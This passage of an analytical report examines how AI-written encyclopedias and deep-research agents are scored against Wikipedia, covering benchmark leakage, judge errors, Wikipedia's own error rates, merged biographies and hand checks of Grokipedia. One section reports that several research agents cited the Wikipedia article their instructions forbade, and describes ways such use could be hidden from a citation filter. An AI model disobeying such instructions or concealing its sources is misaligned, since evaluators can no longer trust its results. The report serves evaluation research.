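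Researchers could learn more from the gap by sorting the claims that contradict Wikipedia according to whether the cited page supports them, then having people research each disputed point in other sources. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a related way to build a benchmark, in which verification agents can challenge existing labels by giving reasons and experts audit the labels. Such work is still unusual, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability.

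### Agents that read the forbidden article

The instructions prohibited using Wikipedia, but several agents cited the Wikipedia article that theirs would be compared with. A third of Perplexity's claims cited it, as did 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Wang and colleagues removed every claim that cited it before measuring how many of Wikipedia's facts the remaining claims covered.

This filter works only if the agent cites the source it actually used. An agent could read the Wikipedia article, follow a footnote to a newspaper and cite the newspaper. It could also find a copy of the article on another website, or use Wikipedia's section headings to decide what to search for. The rule for pairing claims with citations can also hide text taken from Wikipedia, because it assigns an uncited sentence the next citation in the text, whatever that is. There is no leakage rate for Tongyi or Deep Researcher.

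The filter can also be too strict, since it removes facts that the agent would have found elsewhere if it had obeyed. Perplexity's 29% could therefore be too high or too low.

The three agents that cited the forbidden article most have the three highest scores for fact coverage, even after filtering. This may be because the filter missed some leakage, or because these agents search more thoroughly, so they find more facts and also come across Wikipedia more often.

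The same three agents have the lowest rates of conflict with Wikipedia, and here leakage may matter more. Wang and colleagues describe the filter only for fact coverage. If they did not also apply it to the conflict rates, claims taken from Wikipedia would have lowered those rates, because such claims hardly ever contradict it. Suppose none of them do. Dividing each conflict rate by the share of claims that did not cite the article then gives a rate for the agent's other claims:

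| Agent | Reported conflict with Wikipedia | Without claims citing the article |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 9.2% |

Perplexity goes from second-best of the eleven to second-worst, and the lead of the two Gemini agents over OpenAI's disappears.

Search logs are better evidence of leakage than citations because they record what an agent opened as well as what it cited. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a different team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), used logs to look for leakage of medical exam questions. They found that agents often came across the questions or even the answers online, which inflated scores by up to 4%. The team also examined the text of the pages, because an earlier method that checks only for addresses on one site hosting test data misses copies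 on forums and exam websites. They recommend closed search environments and public logs.

Some newer tests check whether agents find the reference answers or try to prevent it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which covers summaries of medical evidence, audits how often each agent retrieved the reference review and how often it cited it, and compares an open test with a "clean-room" version. SciConBench adds new questions every month and runs agents in software that prevents them from looking up the answers.

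### People checked the writing scores only

Five annotators, all described as PhD-level, compared ten pairs of articles, each with one from Wikipedia and one from an agent. They judged each pair on 39 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched 84% of the 390 judgements. The annotators saw the articles without references or citation marks because the exercise was about writing quality.

Wang and colleagues report no such check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which extracted all the facts and gave all the factual verdicts, so the size of its errors is unknown for every column in the results table. The conflict rates are the most vulnerable because they are small. If Gemini wrongly saw a contradiction in 3% of claims, that alone could account for the entire rate of conflict with sources for Perplexity or LangChain with GPT-5. Fact coverage is probably safer, at least as evidence that the agents omitted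 a lot. Gemini would have to miss more than a third of Wikipedia's facts for the best agent's true coverage to be above two thirds.

### Newer agents and a different test

Wang and colleagues collected the agents' articles in December 2025. Stronger models have come out since, but there seem to be no published results for them on the same test. In October 2026, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the original figures when comparing its benchmark with earlier ones.

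DRBench Pro also measures how much of Wikipedia's content an agent covers, but in a different way. Huang and colleagues start from an article, such as the one on the temperance movement, and follow its links up to three steps away. A language model turns part of this network into a broad research question and about 300 hidden checks, each of which asks whether the report covers the relation between two linked subjects. The score for each question is:

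coverage = √(breadth × depth)

Breadth gives equal weight to ten branches of the subject, and depth gives the most weight to the branches the report follows furthest. On a question about the film and television producer Lew Grade, Perplexity's agent had a breadth of 27.3 and a depth of 55.2, for a score of 38.8. Grok 4.5 had a breadth of 54.5 and a depth of 29.8, for a score of 40.3.

Claude Opus 5 had the best average on DRBench Pro, 57.0%. Most of the difference between this score and the 30.8% in the Wiki Live Challenge comes from the change of test, since OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49.5% on DRBench Pro, about twice the 25.1% it got on the earlier test. Within DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5 leads the older agent by 7.6 points.

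On 3,695 of these verdicts, from 12 reports, the judge matched the human-reviewed labels with an average F1 of 0.89.

DRBench Pro also helps explain why coverage is low. In one experiment, seven models could search only a saved copy of Wikipedia, and Huang and colleagues compared the text each model retrieved with the report it wrote. The reports did not fully cover 47% of the relations that the retrieved text fully covered. Wang and colleagues take low fact coverage as a sign that agents are far worse than Wikipedia's editors at gathering information, but some of the gap may come from information the agents found and then left out, sometimes for good reason.

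Length also affects coverage, but only modestly. When Huang and colleagues asked for about 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by nearly half and their coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma's reports grew from about 640 words to 1,035, and their coverage rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. But in the main test, Grok 4.5 covered more in 1,700 words than Perplexity's agent did in 9,000. The Wiki Live Challenge doesn't adjust for length.

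Other recent tests on Wikipedia subjects grade articles with rubrics instead of counting facts. Zhang, Hu and Ou (2026), in *GEIS*, had GPT-5.4 write on 20 subjects and used Wikipedia's versions as examples of quality, not as correct answers. Correctness is only one part of their rubric's content score, so the rubric gives no error rate. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote single sections of highly rated articles, given only the title and heading.

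A high mark for writing is also weak evidence of good sourcing. *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,000 questions with evidence from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Many models scored well on report quality but much lower on citations. A report could earn credit for its final answer only if it cited relevant evidence and supported every intermediate claim on a prepared list. Between 3.8% and 11.5% of reports met both conditions, depending on the model and set-up. The rule is strict, since a report that reaches the right answer through different intermediate claims fails.

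## How accurate Wikipedia is as a reference

When an AI-written article conflicts with Wikipedia, most audits count it as the AI's error. This is fair only if Wikipedia is right, and there is little evidence on how often it is. FutureHouse's graders checked only Wikipedia's statements about genes, and only against the sources cited for them. Two other studies cover more subjects. In one, experts looked for errors in science articles, and in the other, researchers searched the whole encyclopedia for statements that contradict each other.

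### Wikipedia against Britannica

In December 2005, the journal *Nature* published a comparison of Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica. Its reporters chose 50 scientific subjects, took an article on each from both websites and sent each pair to an expert, without revealing which article came from which encyclopedia. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. They returned 42 usable reviews, and the reporters turned the comments into counts:

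| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreted concepts | 4 | 4 |
| Inaccuracies in the article on Dmitry Mendeleev | 19 | 8 |

The article on Mendeleev accounts for 11 of the 39 inaccuracies that separate the two encyclopedias. Without it, the totals are 143 and 115. The remaining gap could be due to chance, because there are so few articles and the errors are concentrated in some of them.

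The counts don't give a false-claim rate either, because they include omissions and nobody counted the correct claims. If an article had four inaccuracies, at most 4% of its claims would be false if it made 100 claims, but at most 1% if it made 400.

Britannica's publisher demanded a retraction. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) objects to the headline, which described Wikipedia as coming "close" to Britannica even though Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. It also objects to the material the experts received. One expert read only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then listed as omissions points that the rest of the article covered. Another received passages from two chemistry articles, joined by a sentence that Britannica attributes to *Nature*'s editors. A few texts came from Britannica's yearbooks or its student edition.

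The publisher also complained that nobody had checked the experts' corrections. One expert wanted the Italian town of Crotone spelled "Crotona", although the US authority on place names prefers Britannica's spelling. Another thought the article on the Haber-Bosch process should include the chemical equation, and *Nature* counted its absence as an omission.

*Nature* (2006) refused to retract the article. Its editors replied that they had compared the two encyclopedias' websites, including whatever yearbook or student articles Britannica's site returned, and had shortened some articles from both to make the lengths comparable. They acknowledged not checking the experts' corrections, but saw no reason why mistakes should favour either side, because the experts did not know which encyclopedia each article came from. They added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points.

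Blinding the experts addresses the complaint about unchecked corrections well, but not the complaint about excerpts. An expert who sees only an article's introduction will find omissions regardless of who published it. If Britannica's articles had to be cut more often than Wikipedia's, the study made Britannica look worse than it was.

Unchecked corrections can also inflate both totals without changing the ratio between them. If a third of the criticisms of each encyclopedia were mistaken, the true totals would be 108 and 82, and Wikipedia would still have a third more inaccuracies. Similarly, when Saeed and Razniewski revised their scoring, the false-claim rates of LLMpedia and Grokipedia fell by about 90%, but the ratio between them hardly changed.

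The results are also more than twenty years old and cover only science, so they are weak evidence about today's Wikipedia. But they show that a respected encyclopedia with professional editors had errors too. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, told *Nature* that the reference standard is good but imperfect.

### Facts that contradict each other

Finding an error usually requires knowing the right answer. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking for claims that contradict other claims in Wikipedia. If two articles give different birth years for the same person, at least one is wrong.

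The team drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. An AI agent called CLAIRE searched the rest of the encyclopedia for information that conflicted with each fact. CLAIRE reads the results of each search before choosing the next. It can also gather information to distinguish people or places with the same name, and use a language model to explain technical terms. It then scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia.

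CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700 facts (6.3%). People then checked the flagged facts and confirmed 23 contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean between 38 million and 122 million contradicted facts in the whole encyclopedia.

For a separate test collection, Semnani and colleagues confirmed 331 contradictions in articles that Wikipedia's editors consider important. More than half involve numbers. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age as 29 in 1936, but according to Costa's own article, he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34. Almost a quarter of the contradictions are off by only one unit, such as a year or a century.

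The 3.3% is a lower bound on contradictions, because CLAIRE misses some. Half of the test collection contains 196 contradicted facts and 282 others. CLAIRE's accuracy of 69.3% and F1 of 69.6 on this half imply that it found about 168 of the 196, or 86%. If it also found 86% of the contradictions in the random sample, the true rate would be 3.8%. The true rate is probably higher than that, because the annotators used CLAIRE to help build the test collection, so the collection may lack contradictions of the kinds CLAIRE is bad at finding.

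However, the share of Wikipedia's facts that are false could be lower or higher than 3.3%. It could be lower because when two facts conflict, one of them is usually right. If every wrong fact conflicts with exactly one right fact, half of the contradicted facts are wrong, or about 1.6% of all facts. If a wrong date conflicts with the right date in five other articles, only one of the six dates is wrong. The share could be higher because the method misses any error that no other article contradicts, and such errors may be common on obscure subjects.

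Contradictions also affect tests of fact-checking. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that uses Wikipedia's tables as well as its text. One such claim concerns a French nobleman, born in 1492, who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another article dates the title to 1492. A judge would support the claim if given the first article but refute it if given only the table. LLMpedia's judge reads only the Wikipedia article on the subject, so it cannot detect contradictions with other articles.

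The paper also reports inconsistency rates by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. But CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of all the facts in the sample, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. Judging by the chart's caption, they may be each subject's share of the flagged facts. If so, they don't show that Wikipedia is less reliable on history than on mathematics.

### How reference errors change a score

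Suppose that 3.3% of the facts in a reference are wrong. Three articles each make 1,000 claims, all about facts that the reference covers, and the judge makes no mistakes:

| Article | Supported | Refuted | Actually false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the reference | 1,000 | 0 | 33 |
| Written independently, with no errors | 967 | 33 | 0 |
| Written independently, with 1% errors | 957 | 43 | 10 |

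The copy of the reference scores highest even though it has the most false claims. The article without errors loses 3.3 points because it differs from the reference where the reference is wrong.

For an independent article, if a is the share of its claims that are false and e is the share of the reference's facts that are wrong, then:

refuted share = a + e − a × e

This assumes that when the article and the reference are both wrong about something, they are wrong in different ways. If the article's error rate (a) is 1% and the reference's (e) is 3.3%, the refuted share is 4.3%, more than four times the article's real error rate.

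The false-claim rates in recent audits are smaller than this possible reference error. Saeed and Razniewski report a rate of 1.2% for their random sample of LLMpedia articles. On the thousand much-edited titles, they report 0.8% for LLMpedia and 1.8% for Grokipedia. Wikipedia supported or refuted 69.6% of the claims in the random sample. If half of the contradicted facts in Wikipedia are wrong, an independent writer who made no mistakes would have a false-claim rate of about 69.6% × 1.65%, or 1.1%. Wikipedia's errors could therefore account for almost all of LLMpedia's 1.2%.

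If the full 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts were wrong, the same perfect writer would have a false-claim rate of 2.3%, about twice what the audit found. The measured rate could be lower for several reasons. The claims the judge extracts may be basic facts, which Wikipedia seldom gets wrong, or the judge may overlook contradictions. The model may also repeat errors it learned from Wikipedia in training, which the audit would count as supported. The audit cannot separate these effects, so a false-claim rate near 1% could be higher or lower than the model's real error rate.

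Comparisons between encyclopedias are safer, because an error in Wikipedia counts against every independent article that gets the fact right. But an encyclopedia that repeats more of Wikipedia's errors has an advantage. That advantage could matter when two false-claim rates differ by only one point, as those of LLMpedia and Grokipedia do.

### A hand check of 606 refuted claims

People have to research refutations one by one to find out how many are real errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this for medical guidelines rather than encyclopedias in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked the claims against four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. The team had compared the text of every table and figure in this reference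 with the original documents, so copying errors should be rare.

Masimov and colleagues ran each question three times with four search methods, so the same claim often came up more than once. They checked all 606 refuted verdicts by hand, and a practising doctor reviewed the ones that seemed to be real contradictions:

| What the check found | Refuted verdicts | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 (47%) | 59 (37%) |
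| The claim agreed with the guidelines, and the judge was wrong | 235 (39%) | 75 (47%) |
| The claim was correct by another source, and the guidelines did not directly contradict it | 50 (8%) | 18 (11%) |
| The claim followed another edition of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 (5%) |

Fewer than half of the refutations were real contradictions. CLAIRE's flags were about as unreliable, with 23 of 44 confirmed. The verdicts in the last two rows, 14% of the total, are mainly due to the limits of the reference. In the third row, the judge should have answered "unverifiable". In the fourth, the claim was correct according to one edition and is an error only if the reader wants the other.

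A second AI judge could only partly replace the human check. Given the same evidence, GPT-5.4 upheld 82% of the real contradictions but also 48% of the refutations that people had classed as the first judge's errors. Keeping only the refutations that both judges upheld would have raised the share of real contradictions from 47% to 61%, but 50 real ones would have been lost. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have been biased toward its own claims.

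The first judge also accepted false claims. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found five errors. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The sample included extra claims that the second judge had disputed, so the estimated error rate for all accepted claims is lower, at 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, more than the 284 real contradictions the judge caught.

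These percentages do not apply directly to encyclopedias, because guidelines contain many exact thresholds and graded recommendations, which are easy to confuse. In LLMpedia's human check, the annotator rejected only 18% to 27% of the refutations, but had seen the judge's verdicts first. LLMpedia's judge, gpt-4.1-nano, is a smaller model from the same series as GPT-4.1-mini, so there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable.

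### Outdated, thin and disputed articles

A Wikipedia article can be correct when an editor writes it and wrong a few years later. If an AI-written article gives a town's latest population and Wikipedia still has the old one, a judge may mark the newer figure as false. Semnani and colleagues list outdated information as one cause of contradictions within Wikipedia, and they classed 7.9% of the contradictions in their test collection as conflicts over dates, durations or the order of events. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged two facts as contradictory when each was true of a different period.

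Wikipedia's editors correct many errors. Semnani and colleagues looked at an earlier collection of contradictions, which relied on warning labels that editors had put on articles, and found that editors had since resolved many of the contradictions. An audit that uses an old copy of Wikipedia misses such corrections.

Wikipedia's coverage is uneven, which can make a model seem less accurate on some regions or groups of people than on others. If Wikipedia has 4,000 words on a French composer and 300 on a Ghanaian one, a model that knows both equally well will make many more claims about the second that can't be checked against Wikipedia. Auditors need to compare subjects with similar amounts of evidence before they can attribute the difference to the model.

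Obscure articles are also easier to manipulate. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports a discussion in which Sage Ross, a longtime editor, explained that AI makes it easy to write promotional text in Wikipedia's neutral style. Chatbots quickly pick up new Wikipedia edits, so even little-read articles are now worth manipulating. A research agent could repeat a claim from such an edit within days, and an audit that checked the claim against the same article would mark it as supported.

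Contested subjects may have no single right answer. One of *Nature*'s experts objected to the term "early *Homo sapiens*" in Britannica and wanted "*Homo heidelbergensis*". Encyclopædia Britannica replied that many specialists make this distinction and many do not. Whichever term the reference uses, a strict judge could mark the other wrong in an article. Differing definitions account for 10.6% of the contradictions in Semnani and colleagues' collection.

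Annotators need rules even for deciding whether two numbers contradict each other. Semnani and colleagues describe a population listed as 4.8 million in one article and 5 million in another, which is a contradiction only if rounding isn't allowed. They gave their annotators guidelines for such cases. Two audits with different guidelines would report different false-claim rates for the same text.

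### Circular evidence and AI text

A reference is most useful as a check when its errors are independent of the article's. Models learn from Wikipedia, so AI-written articles share some of its errors. Checking against the web instead only partly solves this, because journalists and other writers also use Wikipedia. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) refers to cases, documented as early as 2009, in which the media picked up invented facts from Wikipedia and its editors later cited the media reports as evidence. LLMpedia's web search excludes Wikipedia, but it can't filter out a newspaper article whose author took a fact from there.

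Much of the web now also contains AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages that a web crawler could reach in August 2026 had text that AI had written or edited. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes AI-edited text and is corrected for the detector's known errors, while the second counts only English pages with significant signs of AI authorship. Neither is an estimate for the better-known websites that LLMpedia's program prioritizes, where the share could be quite different.

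AI-written web pages can make a false claim look well supported. If two models learned the same mistake and one of them wrote a page containing it, a judge could use that page to confirm the mistake in the other model's article.

Wikipedia cites some of these pages. The French news site Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites with mostly AI-generated content. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Some of these references may be sound, because a site may have published human-written work when an editor cited it and switched to AI later.

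People have also pasted AI text directly into Wikipedia. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* reports a 2024 estimate that more than 5% of new articles contained passages that AI had probably written. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, used the AI-text detector Pangram to check 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), all created after the launch of ChatGPT.

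The staff then read the flagged articles. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% had invented sources, but more than two thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation failed verification. Such a sentence can still be true, but no one has confirmed it. If another model makes the same claim, an audit that uses the article as a reference will count the claim as supported only because a second AI also made it.

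Wikipedia's editors have responded with stricter rules on AI text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a policy that lets administrators quickly remove AI-generated articles meeting certain criteria. In March 2026, the English Wikipedia community banned adding text from chatbots, except for some translation and light copyediting. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of its students' text that Pangram flags as AI-written has fallen since mid-2025 to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text is in drafts and exercises. But the organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

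Most of Wikipedia's text predates ChatGPT, so AI writing probably affects only a small part of it. The risk is greater for tests that use new articles, such as the Wiki Live Challenge, though the Challenge's articles had passed Wikipedia's Good Article review, which should catch some problems.

### Better references and what they cost

Using two references reduces the effect of errors in either one. Suppose that 3.3% of the facts in each are wrong, independently of each other, and that an audit counts a claim as refuted only if both contradict it. A correct claim that both cover would then count as refuted about once in 900 cases, instead of once in 30 with a single reference. However, the audit can check fewer claims this way. If each reference covers 70% of the claims, also independently, both cover only 49%, and the rest become unverifiable. Accuracy does not improve if one reference took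 its facts from the other.

Using a copy of Wikipedia saved on a specific date lets other researchers repeat an audit with the same evidence. It also prevents anyone from editing the reference after seeing the AI's article. However, the copy keeps every error that editors later fix, and an AI article with newer information may lose points for it. A copy from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would contain almost no chatbot text, but it would lack four years of events and corrections.

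The most direct remedy is to have people research each disagreement in other sources. *Nature*'s editors did not ask their experts for sources because, in a phrase Britannica quotes, it would have been "simply too time consuming". But modern audits report few refutations; LLMpedia's public audit has 254. Semnani and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact and earned at least $16 an hour. At that speed and rate, checking all 254 refutations would take about 28 hours and cost about $440.

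The real cost would probably be higher, because those annotators were given a report with the evidence and arguments for both sides. They had to decide only whether Wikipedia contradicted a fact, not which side was right. At the $10 to $20 per statement that FutureHouse paid its biologists, checking the same 254 claims would cost about $2,500 to $5,100. Whole articles take longer still. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles that Pangram had flagged.

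Researching only the refuted claims would also correct scores that are too low but not scores that are too high. In the example with 1,000 claims, it would restore the 3.3 points that the independent, error-free article lost. The copied article would keep its perfect score, because the reference supports all 33 of its false claims. To find such claims, people would also have to check a sample of supported claims against sources other than Wikipedia.

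## Grokipedia articles checked by hand

People can find errors in their own biographies that no reference work would reveal. Bill Adair teaches journalism at Duke University and founded the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) checked two Grokipedia articles under his own name. One is about him, and the other gives him a baseball career that belonged to someone else.

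### Thirty-two errors in 5,600 words

Adair found 32 errors in the article about himself, which is labeled as fact-checked by Grok. He classes seven as hallucinations, meaning details that Grok seems to have made up. These include false claims that he won an award from Manhattan College and that PolitiFact began by checking claims in a race for mayor of Tampa. The other 25 were other kinds of mistakes.

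Wikipedia's article on Adair has 700 words and, by his count, no errors. Grokipedia's has 5,600 words and 32 errors, or 5.7 errors per thousand words. At that rate, a 700-word article would average four errors and, if errors occur independently, would have none only about 2% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The longer article may have a higher error rate because it has to include obscure details, which are easier to get wrong than the well-documented facts a short article can keep to.

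If the Grokipedia article makes about one claim every 20 words, it has about 280 claims, and 32 errors would be a false-claim rate of about 11%. That is six times the 1.8% that Saeed and Razniewski measured on famous subjects. The two figures come from very different articles, but the checking method also affects the rate. A judge that could check claims only against Wikipedia's 700-word article could refute few of Adair's 32 errors, and would probably mark inventions such as the Manhattan College award as unverifiable.

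Adair's figures of 5.7 errors per thousand words and 11% of claims describe one article and are not estimates for Grokipedia as a whole. He did not choose the article at random, and people are more likely to publish a check of an article that annoyed them than of one that got everything right. As the article's subject, he also knows unpublished facts and may object to descriptions that another reader would accept. Nobody repeated his count, and unlike FutureHouse's blinded graders, he knew which encyclopedia he was reading.

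Adair may also have missed some errors. *DeepFact* describes a way to test for this. Specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from AI research reports, and claims with known answers were hidden among them. Some of the hidden claims were sentences from the reports, altered to contain an error such as a misattributed citation or an overgeneralisation. *DeepFact* concludes from the results that expert verification is unreliable. The same method would make a count like Adair's easier to interpret. If someone planted 20 errors in the article and he caught 15, the 32 real errors he found would suggest about 43 real errors in total, provided the planted ones were no easier to spot.

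Adair gives the writing a D but credits Grokipedia with adding content and context that Wikipedia often lacks. He thinks AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and can add balance where an article needs it, and that Wikipedia's editors could learn from this. Wikipedia's article on him is accurate, but he complains that it highlights trivial events in his career, underplays bigger ones and includes no criticism of his work.

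### Two men in one article

Grokipedia's other article, titled simply "Bill Adair", merges the journalist with Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, a baseball player and manager who died in 2002. These are four of its claims:

| Claim about "Bill Adair" | True of |
|---|---|
| He hit 20 home runs in a season for the Montgomery Rebels | The baseball manager |
| He briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 | The baseball manager |
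| He created PolitiFact | The journalist |
| He teaches journalism at Duke University | The journalist |

Each claim is true of someone, but nobody has had both careers. The journalist found so many errors in this article that he couldn't count them all. An automatic checker could nevertheless give these four claims a perfect score. With a program that searches for evidence by name, as LLMpedia's web check does, it could happen like this:

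1. The program searches for "Bill Adair" and nothing else.
2. It keeps up to three pages and joins their text together. Suppose one is a baseball site's page on the manager and another is Duke's page on the professor.
3. The judge takes the claims one at a time. It finds the home runs on the first page and PolitiFact on the second, so it marks both claims as supported. The other two pass in the same way.
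4. The program counts four supported claims out of four, a supported share of 100%.

Checking against Wikipedia would work only slightly better. If the name leads to the manager's article, the judge would mark the two baseball claims as supported and find nothing on the other two. The supported share would fall to 50%, but the false-claim rate would still be zero.

Searching by name can also penalise an article that is about the right person. LLMpedia's *Bill Adair* has the same ambiguous title but opens by describing the journalist, perhaps because the subject came from a link in LLMpedia's article on PolitiFact. If the program fetched only the manager's page, it could not confirm that the journalist founded PolitiFact.

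### Checking each person against one page

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied this problem in AI-written biographies. In one example, a Llama model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley from Wikipedia passages. The biography combines the birth year of a swimmer named Dick Hanley (1936) with the death year of an American football coach of the same name (1970). Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%.

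Their repair, D-FActScore, adds two steps between splitting the text into claims and judging them. First, it groups the claims by the person they seem to describe, as a reader with no other knowledge would understand the text. If the text makes clear that it covers two Dick Hanleys, there are two groups. If it reads as one life, there is one. The program then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group, and the judge may use only that page for all the claims in the group. The formula is:

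D-FActScore = claims supported by their own group's page ÷ all claims

Two of the four claims about Bill Adair describe one man, and the other two describe another man with the same name. The claims read as if they describe one person, so they form one group. Each man's page supports only two of them, so the score is 50% instead of 100% whichever page the program picks.

To see how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 on average. They gave each model the five Wikipedia passages that best matched a name and asked for a biography. Three annotators then scored 100 biographies by each of three models:

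| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for people with the same name. Llama almost always wrote a single biography, which often included facts about more than one person. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore, so ignoring whether the facts are about the same person can change which model looks more accurate. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully, which made its individual claims more accurate, while Tulu was better at separating facts about different people.

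These models are old, and Chiang and Lee chose the names to be difficult, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about Grokipedia. But the result does show that looking things up doesn't prevent such mistakes, since the models had accurate passages to work from and the page titles often showed which Dick Hanley was which.

An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it was too lenient. For Llama, the annotators' D-FActScore was 16.4 points below their FActScore, while the automatic gap was 8.9 points, about half as large.

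The repair has other limits. It penalises only the claims that don't fit the best-matching person. If nine claims in ten describe the manager and one gives him the journalist's Pulitzer Prize, the score is still 90%. An article that describes the wrong man from start to finish could score 100%, because the program would match it to that man's page. The method also needs evidence already sorted by person. Wikipedia provides this, but a web search for a common name returns pages about different people. Chiang and Lee leave that problem to future work. One approach they suggest is to check whether the pages link to each other, for example whether a LinkedIn profile links to a homepage that lists the person's publications.

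### PolitiFact's citation check, and a mistake in it

Hand checks can also test whether an article's citations support it. PolitiFact did this two weeks after Grokipedia's launch, a year before its founder checked his own entry. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, describes these problems:

| Grokipedia article | Problem |
|---|---|
| Monday | A 96% match with Wikipedia's text, according to a plagiarism checker, but without Wikipedia's 22 references |
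| Culminating point | Cites the wrong chapter of a book by the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz |
| "Hello" (Adele song) | Cites several Instagram reels with unattributed, second-hand information |
| Feist (singer) | Adds that her father died in May 2021 and cites a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs |

The Feist example is a clear citation error, since a 2017 article can't report a death in 2021, but Tuquero does not say whether the date of death is right.

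PolitiFact originally included another example. Grokipedia's article on the Nobel Prize in Physics stated, without a source, that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the ceremony. PolitiFact thought this was wrong because the medicine prize had come first in recent years. Caulfield, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, showed that PolitiFact had confused the order in which the prizes are announced, which starts with medicine, with the order in which they are presented, which starts with physics. He noticed this after running the claim through an AI research prompt he had written, then confirmed the order with the ceremony's programme and a video. PolitiFact checked with the Nobel Foundation and removed the example in December 2025.

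Professional fact-checkers made this mistake in one of a handful of examples, after reading the claim and looking for evidence. An AI judge could easily make the same mistake. When Caulfield tried the claim in Google's AI Mode, the free version also mixed up the two orders, while the paid version got the answer right.

Caulfield argues that people too readily call any AI error a hallucination and then stop looking for its cause. In his experience, many errors come from joining two different things or trusting a bad source. Adair's count fits this, since only seven of the 32 errors he counted (22%) were inventions. Anyone correcting an encyclopedia needs to know the cause, because confusing two men with the same name and repeating a bad source require different fixes.

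Tuquero gives examples but doesn't say how many articles or citations PolitiFact reviewed, so the check can't show how common such problems are. The piece lists six Grokipedia articles among its sources.

### Better reviews from other readers

Some people who checked Grokipedia on subjects they knew were more favourable. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (stratofanatic, 2025) reviews the sections on modern poets who have revived this medieval form. The blogger found many true statements and no outright inventions, and thought the article could help a lay reader if Wikipedia disappeared, but also called it "dangerously almost accurate". Grokipedia often cites the blogger's own work, so the blogger is well qualified to spot distortions of that work but less likely to notice errors that came from it.

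In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and has become one of its best-known critics, gave Grokipedia's 5,901-word article on him a C. He judged most of the errors minor and traced several to bad sources. More seriously, the article described his family as only nominally religious, which he called a hallucination, and implied that he had opposed letting anyone edit Wikipedia, although he had brought that model to the project. He sorted the errors by type but didn't count them. He still found Grokipedia's articles substantial and thought that a wider choice of sources gave them richer detail.

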